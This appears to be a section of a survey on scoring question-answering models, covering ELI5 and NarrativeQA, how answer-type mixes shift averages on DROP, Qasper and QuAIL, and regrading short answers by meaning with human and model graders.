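Fan and colleagues' results already suggested that the documents made little difference. One network had a ROUGE-L of 22.7 when given only the question and 22.8 when also given the document. Their best network scored 23.1, compared with 17.5 for a model that copied sentences from the document. But when the researchers checked answers against the documents, about 40% of the copied answers were accurate, compared with only 19% of the best network's. Fluent paragraphs in the forum's style scored higher, and crowdworkers also preferred the network's answer in 57%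 of comparisons.

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, built a system that searched Wikipedia for relevant paragraphs and wrote an answer from them. It took first place on a public leaderboard for ELI5. They then replaced the retrieved paragraphs with random ones from Wikipedia and ran the system again. The results on the validation questions include several answers that no one would call reading:

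| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG, an earlier system with retrieval | 16.1 |
| Answer to a random training question | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR, another system with retrieval | 18.5 |
| The question itself, copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system, random paragraphs | 24.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system, retrieved paragraphs | 24.4 |

Using random paragraphs instead of retrieved ones lowered the system's score by 0.2 points. Human judges could hardly tell the difference either. In one setting, 40% preferred the answer written from retrieved paragraphs and 33% the one written from random paragraphs. In another, 31% preferred the answer from retrieved paragraphs and 37% the one from random paragraphs.

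The system also scored higher on ROUGE-L than the longest human answer, although people preferred the human answer by 68% to 14%. This may be partly because Reddit users read earlier answers and try to add something different, so the human answers to a question overlap less than independent ones would. Length also affects the score, as Krishna and colleagues found that cutting their system's answers short lowered its ROUGE-L.

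The system could answer without using its documents partly because the training set contained paraphrases of most validation questions. Krishna and colleagues checked 300 validation questions by hand and found paraphrases for 81% of them. Fan and colleagues had tried to keep similar questions from appearing in both sets, but their method compared words, so it missed similar questions that were worded differently.

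A ROUGE-L score on ELI5 is therefore no evidence that a model has used its documents. The judges also saw no clear difference between the answers, so the problem isn't only the scoring rule. Poor retrieval doesn't fully explain the result, because the pattern held even for questions where the system had found the right Wikipedia page. The experiment covers only one system. A newer model may well use its documents, but its developers would have to repeat the swap to show this.

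### Graders and rubrics in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests of language models still use both NarrativeQA and ELI5. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) uses 10,444 ELI5 questions for training and 1,056 for testing, and describes the dataset as a way to help models learn to explain complex topics. This is a reasonable use of ELI5, and doesn't depend on whether a model has read a document.

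For NarrativeQA, the main choice now is between token F1 and a model grader. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared the two on full stories. They gave four models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same questions with 12 prompts. All the prompts asked for a short answer, but one was plain and others imitated a quiz show or a crime novel. They used token F1 as the rule-based score, following LongBench, a collection of long-text tests. Token F1 gives "Fifty years" only 0.5 when the gold answer is "50 years". The model grader was Gemini 2.0 Flash.

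If a score measures reading, it should rank the models in nearly the same order whatever the style of the prompt. The average rank correlation between prompts was 0.87 when the grader scored the answers. With token F1, it was 0.59 according to the paper's table and 0.40 according to its text. With only four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. On average, the grader's rankings therefore differed between prompts by less than one such swap, and the F1 rankings by two or more. A developer who tested models on NarrativeQA with a single prompt and token F1 could easily rank them in the wrong order.

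Hua and colleagues had three students judge 600 of GPT-4.1-mini's replies, because stable rankings don't prove that the grader is right. On NarrativeQA, the kappa for agreement between the grader and the students' majority verdict was 0.67, compared with 0.86 to 1.00 on the study's five other datasets. The students agreed with each other only slightly better, at 0.69. A likely reason is that the students and the grader saw only the question, the gold answer and the reply. Without the story, they would not have had enough information to accept "two men" for "drug dealers".

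Gemini also graded its own replies here, since it was one of the four models. Memorization is a further complication because NarrativeQA's books and plot summaries have been on public websites for years, and a current model may have memorized how a story ends before it receives the text.

A single verdict of right or wrong is too coarse for longer answers, so some researchers use checklists or rubrics. *Candidate-Constrained Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LongEval-RAG* (2026) compares ten systems that search for documents and write an answer from them. One of its measures is nugget coverage, the share of key facts that an answer includes. For the question about jellyfish, the key facts might be that they have nerve cells and that these cells respond to light and touch, and an answer could get credit for both in any wording.

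In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also grades each answer to 47 questions with a rubric, scoring it for correctness (whether the facts are consistent) and completeness. The overall grade is the average of the two scores, so a thorough answer with errors can tie with an accurate one that leaves out half the facts. ROUGE-L was less informative. Two of the systems found their documents in effectively the same way, and the study attributes the difference in their ROUGE-L scores mainly to the wording of the final answers.

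## Datasets that mix answer types, and how the mix moves the average

The same reader may ask questions about a text that call for a name, a yes or no, or an explanation, and some that the text doesn't answer. Several datasets therefore include more than one answer type. A model's overall score on such a dataset depends on both how common each type is and how well the model answers it, so changing only the proportions can change which of two models scores higher.

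### Five mixed datasets

For *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) gave annotators a real Google search and a Wikipedia page. Annotators first marked a long answer, which is the earliest paragraph, table or list containing all the information needed. They then marked a short answer, which could be one or more phrases from the long answer, or "yes" or "no". A question can have a long answer without a short one, or no answer at all.

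For *CoQA*, Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018) collected conversations about text passages. The person answering highlighted the text that supported each answer, then edited it into a natural reply. In one story, Jessica is turning 80 and expects visitors. The answer to "How many?" is "Three", supported by the text that names Annie, Melanie and Josh.

The crowdworkers for *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) saw two Wikipedia paragraphs and had to write a question that required both. Most answers are spans, but some comparison questions have yes/no answers. "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?" requires both articles, but "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" would be a poor question for this dataset because the Iron Maiden article alone answers it.

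*A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (Dasigi, Lo and colleagues, 2021) introduced Qasper, a set of 5,049 questions about papers on natural language processing. People who work in the field wrote the questions after reading only a paper's title and abstract. Others then read the whole paper and decided whether it answered the question. If it did, they recorded whether their answer was copied from the paper, was a yes or no, or was written in their own words.

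QuAIL's questions are all multiple choice, but they differ in where the answer comes from. In *Getting Closer to AI Complete Question Answering* (2020), Rogers, Kovaleva and colleagues sort them by whether the answer is in the text, requires general knowledge as well, or can't be found from either. One option is always "not enough information to answer this question". In one story, a beast bites a hunter called Ranur, and his companion shoots Ranur through the heart. The story gives the color of the beast's fur. It doesn't say how quickly Ranur died, but general knowledge suggests he died instantly. Neither the story nor general knowledge reveals what happened to his body.

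| Dataset | Mix | Main score |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | No answer 51%, short phrases 35%, long answer only 13%, yes/no 1% | Separate F1 for long and short answers |
| CoQA | Yes 11.1%, no 8.7%, unanswerable 1.3%, other answers 78.9% | Token F1 |
| HotpotQA | Spans 94%, yes/no 6% | EM and token F1 |
| Qasper | Extractive 51.8%, abstractive 24.2%, yes/no 13.9%, unanswerable 10.2% | Token F1 |
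| QuAIL | Text-based 33%, world knowledge 56%, unanswerable 11% | Accuracy |

Some of these percentages are uncertain. HotpotQA's come from a sample of 100 questions, so the true share of yes/no answers could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%. The 1% for Natural Questions comes from *A BERT Baseline for the Natural Questions*, as quoted by Papers with Code, a catalog of datasets. Qasper's percentages count answers, not questions, and many questions have more than one answer. *Detect, Retrieve, Comprehend* (2022) gives the total as 7,993 answers.

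CoQA's figures are also hard to reconcile. In CoQA, 33.2% of answers do not occur in the passage. *Technical report on Conversational Question Answering* (2019) classifies 78.8% of these as yes or no, 14.3% as spans edited for fluency, 5.1% as counts and 1.8% as choices offered in the question. That would make yes/no answers 26% of the dataset, but the table above gives 19.8%. The breakdown comes from 100 conversations, which may not have been typical.

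### When annotators disagree about the type

Annotators can disagree about whether a question has a short answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues had 25 people annotate the search "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle". Fourteen chose "to the lungs" or part of it, six chose more precise phrases, and five decided there was no adequate short answer. The *QA Dataset Explosion* survey by Rogers and colleagues cites an estimate that nearly half the questions in Natural Questions are ambiguous.

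Each development and test question in Natural Questions has five annotations. If at least two of the five contain an answer, the model must give an answer that one of the annotators chose. Otherwise it must give none. Suppose that a share p of all annotators would find an answer, and that the five work independently. The probability that the rule treats the question as answerable is then

P(answerable) = 1 − (1 − p)⁵ − 5p(1 − p)⁴

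If half of all annotators would find an answer to a question, it has an 81% chance of being labeled answerable in the test data. In the training data, where each question has only one annotation, the chance is 50%. The training and test data can therefore have different mixes of labels, even though their questions come from the same source.

In Qasper, annotators agreed 90% of the time on whether a question was answerable. Each reply is scored only against the gold answer it matches best, so if one annotator wrote a phrase and another marked the question unanswerable, either reply can get full marks. To break scores down by type, *Detect, Retrieve, Comprehend* matches each reply to the most similar gold answer. When the gold answers differ in type, the model's reply can determine which type the question counts toward, so two models' yes/no scores may cover different questions.

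Reddy and colleagues collected three extra gold answers for each of CoQA's development and test questions. To reduce disagreement, they asked the new annotators to guess the original answer, then showed it to them before the next question. In a pilot, this raised human F1 by 5.4 points. The final human score of 88.8 therefore partly reflects practice at predicting how another person would phrase an answer.

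HotpotQA and QuAIL set each question's type before anyone wrote it. HotpotQA's collection program showed workers when to write a yes/no question. QuAIL's form had a separate field for each of nine question types, and the researchers kept the writer's label even when another type also fitted. They checked two samples of 180 questions and found that 6.7% of those written with automatic checks and 11.7% of those edited by students had the wrong type. They define causality questions as requiring world knowledge but group them with the text-based questions in their results, which would raise the text-based share from 33% to 44%.

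### The overall score as a weighted average

Suppose a test has n questions, of which nₜ are of type t, and a model answers cₜ of those correctly. Its overall score is the total number of correct answers divided by n, which can be split up by type:

overall score = Σ cₜ ÷ n = Σ (nₜ ÷ n) × (cₜ ÷ nₜ) = Σ wₜsₜ

Here wₜ is the type's share of the questions and sₜ is the model's score on that type. DROP is a good example, because Dua and colleagues published EM by answer type for two very different models: BERT, which could only copy spans, and NAQANet, which could also calculate. These are their results on the 9,536 development questions:

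| Answer type | Share | BERT's EM | Points added for BERT | NAQANet's EM | Points added for NAQANet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 61.94% | 14.5 | 8.98 | 44.0 | 27.25 |
| Single span | 31.71% | 64.6 | 20.48 | 58.2 | 18.46 |
| Several spans | 4.77% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Date | 1.57% | 38.7 | 0.61 | 28.7 | 0.45 |
| Overall | | | 30.07 | | 46.16 |

The sums match the published overall scores, 30.10 for BERT and 46.20 for NAQANet, apart from rounding. NAQANet's 16-point lead comes entirely from number answers. BERT did better on single spans and dates, and neither model got any multi-span answer exactly right.

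Now suppose that a test has only numbers and single spans, and that both models keep the scores they have on each. If x is the share of spans, then

BERT = 14.5(1 − x) + 64.6x = 14.5 + 50.1x

NAQANet = 44.0(1 − x) + 58.2x = 44.0 + 14.2x

The two are equal when 35.9x = 29.5, which gives x = 0.82. BERT comes out ahead on any test with a higher share of spans:

| Share of single spans | BERT | NAQANet |
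|---|---|---|
| 34% (DROP's own ratio of spans to numbers) | 31.5 | 48.8 |
| 50% | 39.6 | 51.1 |
| 82% | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| 90% | 59.6 | 56.8 |

With token F1 instead of EM, the crossover is at 84%. Someone who needs a model mainly to look up names and phrases could therefore choose the wrong one by relying on DROP's overall score.

The formula works for any score that is an average over questions, such as accuracy, EM or DROP's F1. It doesn't work for the F1 in Natural Questions, which combines precision and recall over the whole dataset. One system scored 65.1 when the long answer was a paragraph, 66.4 when it was a table or table row, and 32.0 when it was a list or list item. Weighting these scores by how common each answer type is gives an average of about 63, but the system's overall F1 was 54.8. The three scores leave out the questions without a long answer, and any answer the system gave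 to one of those lowered its overall precision.

### What fixed scores by type leave out

The 82% crossover assumes that a model scores the same on spans in any test, so it could change if the added span questions are easier or harder than the ones already there. BERT's EM on DROP's single spans, for example, was about 20 points below its EM on SQuAD 1.1. If the added questions were like SQuAD's, the crossover would also depend on how well NAQANet did on them.

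The calculation also assumes that nobody retrains the models. NAQANet's classifier learned to predict answer types from training data in which most answers are numbers. With more spans in that data, it would probably predict spans more often, which could narrow BERT's lead on span questions. BERT always predicts a span, and Dua and colleagues trained it only on questions that a span could answer.

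Even without retraining, the other questions in a test can change how people answer a particular type. Rogers, Kovaleva and colleagues measured how well volunteers agreed with the question writers on QuAIL, using Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same 0 and 1 points as Cohen's kappa. They tried the full mix of questions, a version without the world-knowledge questions, and a version with only those:

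| Question type | Full mix | Text-based and unanswerable | World knowledge only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.75 | 0.82 | – |
| Characters' beliefs | 0.62 | – | 0.85 |
| Duration of an event | 0.32 | – | 0.37 |
| Unanswerable | 0.25 | 0.83 | – |
| All questions | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

The large change for unanswerable questions makes sense because a reader has to decide how much guessing is allowed when some questions require an educated guess and others have "not enough information" as the right answer. Without the world-knowledge questions, a reader can choose "not enough information" whenever the text doesn't contain the answer. Each type had only about 20 questions in the sample of 180, but a rise from 0.25 to 0.83 is too large to be sampling error alone.

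These figures are alphas, but they are easy to misread as accuracies. Dzendzik and colleagues list human performance on QuAIL as 60.0, apparently from the 0.60 in the table, which would put people only four points above BERT's accuracy of 55.9%. But with four options, an alpha of 0.60 corresponds to agreement on about 70% of questions.

### The same dataset with different mixes

Researchers often remove answer types that don't suit their purpose but keep the dataset's name. *Detect, Retrieve, Comprehend* leaves out Qasper's unanswerable questions. *AttenWalker* (2023) drops the yes/no questions as well, arguing that neither type properly tests reasoning over long documents. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) tests models on Natural Questions without giving them the Wikipedia page, so it omits long answers and the "unanswerable" label, which are nearly impossible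 to predict without it.

The results in Dasigi and colleagues make it possible to estimate how much such choices matter. They trained the same model in several versions, including one that received only the question and one that received the full paper. These are the two versions' token F1 scores on the test set:

| Answer type | Question only | Full paper |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 5.91 | 30.96 |
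| Abstractive | 7.38 | 15.76 |
| Yes/no | 66.36 | 70.33 |
| Unanswerable | 66.67 | 26.21 |

The version that never saw the paper did much better on unanswerable questions, presumably because it often replied "Unanswerable". Combining these scores in different proportions gives very different comparisons:

| Mix | Question only | Full paper |
|---|---|---|
| All four types, in the dataset's proportions | 20.9 | 32.3 |
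| Without unanswerable questions | 15.7 | 33.0 |
| Extractive and abstractive only | 6.4 | 26.1 |
| Unanswerable questions raised to 30% | 31.0 | 30.9 |
| Equal weight for each type | 36.6 | 35.8 |

The published overall scores, 22.5 and 32.8, differ slightly from the first row, probably because the test set's proportions aren't exactly those of the whole dataset. Removing the yes/no and unanswerable questions makes the benefit of reading the paper much clearer, which supports *AttenWalker*'s decision. But it also removes any penalty for inventing answers to questions the paper doesn't answer. If 30% of the questions were unanswerable, the version without the paper would score as well as the one with it. That share isn't extreme, since almost half of SQuAD 2.0's test questions are unanswerable.

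Dataset makers can also change the mix by filtering out easy questions. For HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues set aside the 60% of multi-paragraph questions that existing models could answer with high confidence, and drew the development and test sets only from the hard questions that remained. Questions whose answer must satisfy several conditions made up 32% of a sample of those set aside, but only 15% of a sample from the development set. Such questions therefore count for less in HotpotQA's score than they would have without the filtering.

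### Separate scores, equal weights and small samples

One remedy is to report each type separately. Text Machine's *QuAIL* leaderboard, last updated in June 2021, has an overall column and one for each question type. Natural Questions has separate scores for long and short answers. Among its original systems, one that selected a paragraph and then a phrase had a higher F1 than DocumentQA on long answers (54.8 to 46.1) but a lower F1 on short answers (31.4 to 35.7). Choosing a single best system still requires deciding how much each score should count.

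A high score on one type can also mislead if the other scores are missing. Rogers, Kovaleva and colleagues tested several programs on QuAIL, and one of the simplest compared averages of word vectors. It had the highest accuracy of any system on unanswerable questions, 65.9%, but its overall accuracy was 22.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers think the average vector of a long text is so vague that it tends to resemble the one for "not enough information".

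Weighting answer types equally stops a common type from dominating the average. On DROP, it would give BERT 29.5 and NAQANet 32.7, reducing NAQANet's lead from 16 points to 3. But only about 150 of DROP's development questions have dates as answers, and each would count as much as 39 questions with number answers. BERT's 10-point lead on dates amounts to about 15 questions, and its score on that type has a margin of error of about ±8 points. Most of the sampling error in the equal-weight average would therefore come from the rarest type. On Qasper, equal weighting would put the version that was not given the paper ahead of the one that was.

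The problem is worse when researchers test on only part of a dataset to save time. *KGCaRe* (2026) uses 500 of HotpotQA's 7,405 development questions, and only 25 of those 500 are yes/no questions. One answer therefore changes the yes/no score by four points, and a model with 50% accuracy would have a margin of error of about ±20 points. The sample is large enough for an overall score but too small for a useful comparison on yes/no questions.

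QuAIL avoids small groups by including equal numbers of each of its nine question types, so its overall score doesn't represent any real set of users. Within the unanswerable type, crowdworkers wrote most of the questions about characters and facts, probably because those were the easiest to think of. A model could therefore learn that questions about how long something lasted nearly always have an answer.

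Guesses are also more likely to be correct for some answer types than others, so guessing raises the average more in a dataset with more yes/no questions. Adjusting the yes/no score for chance, as for BoolQ, would reduce this problem, but the average would still depend on the mix of answer types.

A more recent benchmark, *TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025), reports each question type separately for this reason. It has 6,700 questions about 100 conversations in which someone tells a white lie, and the answers are multiple-choice, yes/no, list or free-form. Because these formats have different chance levels, *TactfulToM* uses multiple-choice and list questions for its main results and analyzes free-form answers on their own.

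Two of the question types show what an average would hide. Comprehension questions ask whether a character's statement is true, and justification questions ask why the character said it. The published percentages are consistent with 84 questions of each type, which gives the following scores:

| Model | Comprehension | Justification | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.4% | 53.6% | 62.5% |
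| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.3% | 75.0% | 66.7% |

The two models' averages are only four points apart, but GPT-4o was 13 points better at recognizing the lie and DeepSeek-V3 was 21 points better at explaining it. With 84 questions, a score of 75% has a margin of error of about ±9 points, so the difference in explaining lies is fairly secure. The researchers also split these results by how openly the conversation reveals the truth. The hardest level appears to have only 23 questions of each type, so one answer changes a model's score by more than four points.

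## Regrading short answers by meaning instead of wording

Researchers usually score short answers with EM or token F1, which suit models that copy a phrase from the passage. Current models write sentences, so a correct reply can lose points for its wording alone. To find out how much this matters, several research groups have regraded models' replies by meaning.

### Regrading SQuAD and Natural Questions

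Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, found that wording was already a problem for models that copied from the passage. They collected 23,000 human ratings of SQuAD replies that matched no gold answer exactly. A rater saw the question, the passage, the gold answer and the reply. The reply counted as equivalent if it contained at least the same relevant information as the gold answer and added nothing misleading or excessive, so it could also be better than the gold answer. Raters judged 55% of the pairs equivalent, and F1 was a poor guide to which ones:

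| Question | Gold answer | Reply | F1 | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose army liberated Warsaw in 1806? | Napoleon's | Napoleon | 0 | yes |
| How far will sea levels rise by 2100? | 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | 0 | yes |
| Which teachers are retiring the most? | secondary school teachers | secondary school | 0.80 | yes |
| Apart from sunny days, what is typical of Southern California's weather? | infrequent rain | rain | 0.67 | no |
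| How do people think NP and co-NP are related? | NP is not equal to co-NP | P is not equal to NP | 0.84 | no |

For three SQuAD models, the ratings give an accuracy by meaning:

| Model | EM | F1 | Accuracy by human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 71.6 | 80.8 | 83.3 |
| XLNet | 88.6 | 94.2 | 96.7 |
| Luke | 89.8 | 95.0 | 96.8 |

Compared with human ratings, EM was 7 to 12 points too low, but F1 was only about two points too low. Luke and XLNet were the top two models on the SQuAD 1.1 leaderboard at the time. Luke led by 1.2 points in EM but by only 0.1 in human ratings, which is well within the margin of error, so neither model was clearly better.

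The errors are much larger for models that write their own answers. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) compares EM with human judgement for 12 systems on 301 questions from a version of Natural Questions without passages. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had an EM of 12.6%, but people accepted 71.4% of its answers. With 64 example questions and answers in the prompt, its EM rose 21 points to 33.9%, while its human-judged accuracy rose only four points to 75.8%, presumably because the examples mainly taught the model to answer briefly. With these examples, InstructGPT ranked eleventh of the 12 systems by EM and first by human judgement.

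### Agreement with people, by answer type

Neither study tested current-style models on questions with a passage. Ho and colleagues did so with four datasets: DROP, HotpotQA, Quoref, and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which resembles HotpotQA. Eight models from 2023 and 2024 reasoned step by step and then answered 4,193 questions. For a sample of 200 questions, the researchers judged the replies themselves. They dropped 39 questions because the gold answer was wrong, which left 161 questions and 1,288 replies. They then calculated how well each scoring method's verdicts correlated with their own:

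| Scoring method | Average correlation with people |
|---|---|
| EM | 0.22 |
| F1, with 0.5 or more counted as correct | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B as grader | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as grader | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B as grader | 0.85 |

Correlation is a stricter measure than percentage agreement. If people accept 80 of 100 answers, and a grader accepts the same 80 plus 10 of the 20 they reject, the two agree 90% of the time, but the correlation is only 0.67.

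The sample probably makes EM look worse than it is. None of Llama 3.1 70B's replies in the sample exactly match a gold answer, although the model's EM was 61.0% on all the study's Quoref questions and 34.2% on all its DROP questions. Random sampling would almost never produce this result, so the sample seems to contain only questions on which this model's wording differed from the gold answer. The ranking of the methods is still believable, since these are the questions that need a grader.

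The best grader's agreement with people depended on the semantic answer type:

| Semantic answer type | Questions | Replies | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2 | 16 | 1.00 |
| Number | 42 | 336 | 0.90 |
| Name | 58 | 464 | 0.86 |
| Other phrases | 20 | 160 | 0.86 |
| Place | 30 | 240 | 0.77 |
| Job | 9 | 72 | 0.35 |

Each question has eight replies, so the perfect result for dates comes from only two questions and the poor result for jobs from nine. Of the high results, the one for numbers is the most reliable. When the gold answer is "2" and the reply is that two field goals "were made", a grader only has to find the number in the reply and compare it with the gold answer.

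Job titles are difficult to grade because people often have several, and a reply can list more or fewer than the gold answer. For a question about which profession Willi Forst and Elmer Clifton shared, the gold answer is "actor", and a model's reply listed actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer. In another item, the gold answer is "professional wrestler, actor, and hip hop musician", and the reply was "hip hop artist". The human judge rejected both replies, but the grader accepted them. The grader's instructions were to accept a reply that "matches the gold answer or is a valid alternative", which leaves unclear how to grade a partly correct list.

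Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, found the same leniency with longer lists, mostly in answers that models gave from memory. They report that a grader shown a complete list tends to accept it if most of the items look plausible. They instead split both lists into items and pair the items to maximize total word overlap. A model then grades each pair, and any unpaired item in the reply counts as wrong. This method gives partial credit, which describes both the five-job reply and "hip hop artist" better than a single verdict does. The five-job reply would have a precision of 1/5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.33. "Hip hop artist" would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, for an F1 of 0.50.

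Regrading also changed the ranking of the models. On DROP, Gemma 2 27B had a higher EM than Llama 3.1 70B (45.6% to 34.2%) and a higher F1, but the Qwen grader accepted 75.3% of Gemma's answers and 83.3% of Llama's. Llama often added a percent sign or the word "years" to a number, answering "93.5%", for example, where the gold answer was "93.5". In the most extreme case, Mixtral 8x7B had an EM of 0.1% on DROP, but the grader accepted 60.6% of its answers.

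### Text matching on passages and on multiple choice

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, April 2026) reports a larger comparison of 36 models with downloadable weights on 15 tasks: six multiple-choice tests, five sets of mathematics problems, and four reading datasets (SQuAD 2.0, CoQA, HotpotQA and DROP). Each model had to end its reply with the words "Final answer:" followed, for the reading datasets, by the exact span from the passage. A program extracted whatever followed those words, then compared letters on the multiple-choice tests and used ROUGE-L, not EM or token F1, on the reading datasets.

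The study took its correct verdicts from another language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, which judged whether each reply meant the same as the gold answer. Eleven people checked 3,212 of these verdicts and agreed with 97.5% of them. On the four reading datasets, agreement was between 96.7% and 97.1%. A third of the disagreements were over ambiguous replies. The rest were misreadings, about half by people and half by the model.

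The table gives the score from text matching minus the score from Nemotron's labels, in percentage points, and the average change in a model's rank among the 36:

| Model | Multiple choice | Reading datasets | Rank on reading datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | +0.1 | −28.7 | down 2.1 |
| Llama-3 70B | −1.1 | −18.4 | up 6.5 |
| Qwen-3 4B | −3.2 | −20.2 | up 7.0 |
| Qwen-3 8B | −7.0 | −29.7 | down 7.2 |
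| Qwen-3 32B | −23.8 | −25.1 | down 1.1 |

Gemma-3 27B followed the format almost perfectly, and the program found its final answer on every reading question. All 28.7 points came from comparing that answer with the gold answer, often because the text after "Final answer:" was longer. Multiple-choice answers are letters, which leave little room for extra words, but matching can fail there too, as it did for Qwen-3 32B.

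Compared with grading by meaning, text matching lowered some models' scores much more than others', so it also ranked the models incorrectly. On SQuAD 2.0, Phi-4 14B lost 45.5 points and fell 18 places, while Falcon-3 7B lost 18.0 points and rose 14. The difference between their text-matching scores mostly reflects which model writes shorter answers.

The study then measured how often several methods gave the same verdict as Nemotron:

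| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | CoQA | HotpotQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | 72.3% | 67.0% | 75.6% | 77.0% |
| JudgeLM 33B | 53.5% | 31.8% | 42.2% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 81.1% | 80.9% | 86.3% | 89.5% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 81.1% | 90.0% | 89.6% | 92.5% |
| BERT-as-a-Judge | 89.3% | 88.2% | 90.8% | 88.2% |

The researchers trained BERT-as-a-Judge, a small network, on about a million of Nemotron's labels. It takes about 0.2 seconds per reply on a laptop processor, so it needs far less compute than the other graders in the table. It has the highest agreement on SQuAD 2.0 and HotpotQA, and its training data included questions from both. On CoQA and DROP, which were not in that data, Gemma-3 12B had higher agreement without any special training.

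BERT-as-a-Judge learned from Nemotron, so it may repeat Nemotron's mistakes, but there are too few of these to explain its advantage over text matching. On SQuAD 2.0, people agreed with 97.1% of the Nemotron labels they checked. Even if every wrong label counted in favour of BERT-as-a-Judge and against text matching, BERT-as-a-Judge would still agree with people at least 86.4% of the time (89.3 − 2.9), and text matching at most 75.2% (72.3 + 2.9).

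The researchers also tried using BERT-as-a-Judge only when the program couldn't find a final answer. Agreement on the reading datasets rose from 73.0% to 75.2%, compared with 89.2% when BERT-as-a-Judge graded every reply. Most of the errors therefore came from comparing the words, and better extraction would have fixed little.

### The effect of the answering prompt

If wording has this much influence, a developer can raise a score by asking for shorter answers. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, measured how far this can go. They compared systems that help AI agents remember past events, and one of their tests was LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations spread over many sessions. GPT-4o-mini received the conversation in full each time, and only the answering prompt changed:

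| Answering prompt | Token F1 on LoCoMo |
|---|---|
| From the paper on SimpleMem, a memory system | 18.7 |
| From the original LoCoMo paper | 36.1 |
| A prompt asking for terse answers | 52.9 |

The difference between the first and last prompt is 34 points. If the gold answer is "Sweden", the reply "Sweden" has an F1 of 1, and "The country is Sweden" has 0.40, or 0.50 under SQuAD's rule, which ignores "the". The ten systems in the study's main comparison, which used another model and a model grader, were only 21.5 points apart on LoCoMo. Comparing F1 scores from studies that used different prompts could therefore make a change of style look like a better memory.

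Chen, Gu and colleagues attribute the entire difference to the length of the answers. They don't report a model grader's scores for the three prompts, so some of the difference could come from one prompt producing more correct answers. Format instructions can have that effect. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues let models answer in any form and graded by meaning, the average score was 86.7% on CoQA and 62.0% on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 76.5% and 53.5% when the reply had to end with an exact span. It may be hard for models to reduce a correct answer to a span, but a longer reply also has more chances to include something a grader will accept.

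### Errors by model graders

Kamalloo and colleagues found this leniency when they used InstructGPT to grade its own answers. People had rejected 86 of the 301 answers it gave when its prompt contained no examples. No source supported 47 of these, which were often long and confident, yet InstructGPT accepted 30 of the 47. It also scored the answers given without examples nine points higher than those given with examples, although people had scored them four points lower.

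The same grader was also too strict with other answers. It accepted 232 of the 301 answers, and at least 30 of those were wrong, so it must have rejected at least 13 of the 215 that people accepted. The two kinds of error partly cancelled out, so its overall score for this version, 77.1%, was less than six points too high. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) likewise found that GPT-3.5 often misjudged correct answers and that its verdicts depended on the prompt.

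Stronger graders make fewer of these mistakes. GPT-4 accepted only 9 of the 47 unsupported answers. Ho and colleagues found that when they reworded the prompt or changed its examples, Mistral 7B's correlation with human judgments varied between 0.65 and 0.80, but Qwen 2.5 72B's varied only between 0.85 and 0.88. The instructions still matter. Chen, Gu and colleagues warn that a lenient grading prompt can reverse the ranking of systems on conversational questions, and they used a strict one throughout.

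The choice of grader can also reverse a ranking. These are the shares of Quoref answers that each of three graders in Ho and colleagues accepted:

| Answering model | Mistral 7B as grader | Llama 3.3 70B as grader | Qwen 2.5 72B as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 65.6% | 80.5% | 57.9% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 76.0% | 64.2% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0% | 73.0% | 70.7% |

The Llama grader ranks Mistral 7B v0.1 first of the three models, while the other two graders rank it last. Qwen's ranking is the most credible, because its scores had a correlation of 0.85 with human judgements of Mistral's replies, compared with 0.63 for both other graders. Human judgements are needed to tell which grader to trust, even for a specialised grader. JudgeLM was built for grading, but it agreed with Nemotron less often than text matching did on all four reading datasets.

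Ho and colleagues found little sign that models favour their own answers when grading them. Among replies that didn't match the gold answer, they measured the share that the model that wrote them accepted but all six other graders rejected. This share was below 1% for three of the four models they tested and 5.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. For example, Llama answered "Abigail" when asked for Abigail's nickname, which is Abby, and then accepted that answer as correct. The 5.8% may reflect poor grading more than favouritism, since Ho and colleagues don't report how often Llama alone accepted other models' wrong answers.

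### Wrong gold answers and old scores

Grading by meaning doesn't help when the gold answer is wrong, because the grader will still reject a correct reply, just as EM does. Ho and colleagues dropped 39 questions for this reason, almost a fifth of their sample. The true share in the four datasets may be lower, because such errors would be unusually common in a sample of questions on which a strong model's answer differed from the gold answer.

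Gold answers can also become outdated. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran cite a finding that between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive items in popular factual datasets have outdated answers. Reading comprehension is less affected because each question is about what a fixed passage states.

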